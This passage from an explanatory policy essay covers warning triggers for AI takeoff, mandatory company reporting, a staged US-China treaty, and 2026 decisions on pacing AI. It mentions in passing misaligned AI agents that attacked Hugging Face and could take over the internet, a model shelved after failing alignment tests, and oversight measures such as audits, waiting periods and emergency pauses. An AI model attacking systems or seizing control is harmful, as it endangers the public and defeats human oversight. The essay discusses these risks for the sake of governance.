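Sarma and colleagues at RAND want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them rethink their plans. Two examples are AI completing several-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to abandon plans that assume AGI is far away.

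Both could happen soon. In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. At the recent pace of five percentage points a month, that share would pass 50% around January 2027. A two-week software project is about ten times as long as the day-long tasks that the best public models often finish, a gap of 3.3 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, closing that gap would take about 13 months.

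Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. By these rough figures, RAND's triggers would give 6 to 18 months of warning. In that time, a government could use powers it already has, but it probably could not negotiate a treaty from scratch.

Reaching a trigger may also produce no response. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people argue about what they mean, and the right response depends on the circumstances. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically.

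These are good reasons not to automate the response, but if a trigger leads only to reassessment, a government can easily use it as an excuse to keep waiting. The government could reduce this problem by naming an official who must respond to the trigger by a fixed date, without deciding the response in advance.

It would also need to check the indicators often. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They suggest tracking several indicators in real time, as financial traders do.

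#### Mandatory reports from AI companies

Most of these signs appear first inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what they have to measure. They suggest that the leading developers give governments and outside auditors standardized reports on:

- how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers
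- what share of research contributions comes from AI
- how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient
- who decides to give AI a larger role in research, and how people oversee it
- what incidents their internal systems have caused

The spending figures would help economists estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips. The data on AI's contributions and on algorithms could show that such acceleration had begun. Auditors could also work inside the companies, much as American nuclear inspectors work inside power plants.

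Such reports would probably give the earliest reliable warning, and they would cost far less than a halt. But they would have to become more frequent as AI progress sped up. If progress were ten times as fast, a quarterly report would cover progress that now takes two and a half years.

Reports also don't stop anything by themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare other measures in advance and use them as evidence comes in. For example, governments could limit how much more capable AI may become in a given period, or arrange for data centers to pause particular AI research jobs in an emergency. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except the one it favors.

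#### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China could work up to their treaty in six stages:

1. The two countries declare their support for responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems and data centers, and announce large training runs in advance.
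3. They negotiate limits on training and test methods of inspection.
4. The full treaty takes effect, including the ban on large training runs.
5. The world works on alignment and the other problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

Advance notice of training runs would be especially useful because it comes before the model exists. The yearly exchanges would be much less useful because, if time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year.

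The early stages would make a halt quicker to set up, but they would not slow AI. The plan also has no dates and moves forward only as political support grows. If takeoff is fast, the two countries could still be testing inspections when it starts. Scher and colleagues present the stages as one possible path rather than a recommendation.

### The case against waiting

Scher and colleagues would prefer to stop much sooner. Since dangerous abilities are hard to predict, they think a clear warning may come only after someone has trained a dangerous model.

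They also think waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. Factories keep making chips that inspectors would have to find. Large secret government AI sites probably did not exist when they wrote in 2025, but countries may build some as they recognize how much AI could shift the balance of power. New suppliers could also enter the chip industry, making production harder to monitor.

These arguments show that *q* rises over time, but not when to stop, because they would have been just as valid in 2015. They are stronger now because AI is much closer to automating AI research, the outcome Scher and colleagues want a halt to prevent. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest there was still time in October 2026, though perhaps not much.

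Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a different reason to act now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

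A pause of this kind would provide evidence that waiting can't, because it would help reveal whether China is willing to stop. But the United States would have to find out quickly, since its lead over Chinese developers is short.

### What companies and governments decided in 2026

Governments and companies mostly chose to keep going with somewhat more caution. The leaders of the biggest AI companies called for a slower pace on September 12, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI threatens humanity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that morning, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

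In the essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

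The other steps depend on competitors and governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their statements were only a bid for favorable regulation or an election stunt.

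#### The United Nations and Congress

World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later that month, but the meetings did not oblige anyone to stop. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, use common standards for testing models, and disclose incidents better.

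Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence in the same week. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. But in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) writes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

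The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could reveal a danger earlier, but the companies would still decide what to do about it.

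#### OpenAI and Anthropic hold back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI discovered the problem after training the model but before the public could use it. That is soon enough to protect customers, but it could be too late if a model is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

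*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

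Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company with close rivals but hardly slows AI as a whole if research continues.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen it. The AI Futures Project modeled both versions:

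| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout takeoff. The longer version also assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, a waiting period does more than the training delay because it slows the loop in which AI helps build better AI. It also gives evaluators time to examine each model before it influences the next one.

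Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Slowing down in the United States alone would probably not give him the extra year or two he wants for alignment, because he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, which makes an agreement with China even more important.

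#### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have taken a few early steps. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, similar to the secure channels in Scher and colleagues' second stage. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, said that AI should always remain under human control.

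The two countries could use a hotline to pass on a warning within hours, which matters if takeoff is fast. But unless they have already agreed on what to stop and how to check that it has stopped, they would have to begin negotiating after the warning arrived.
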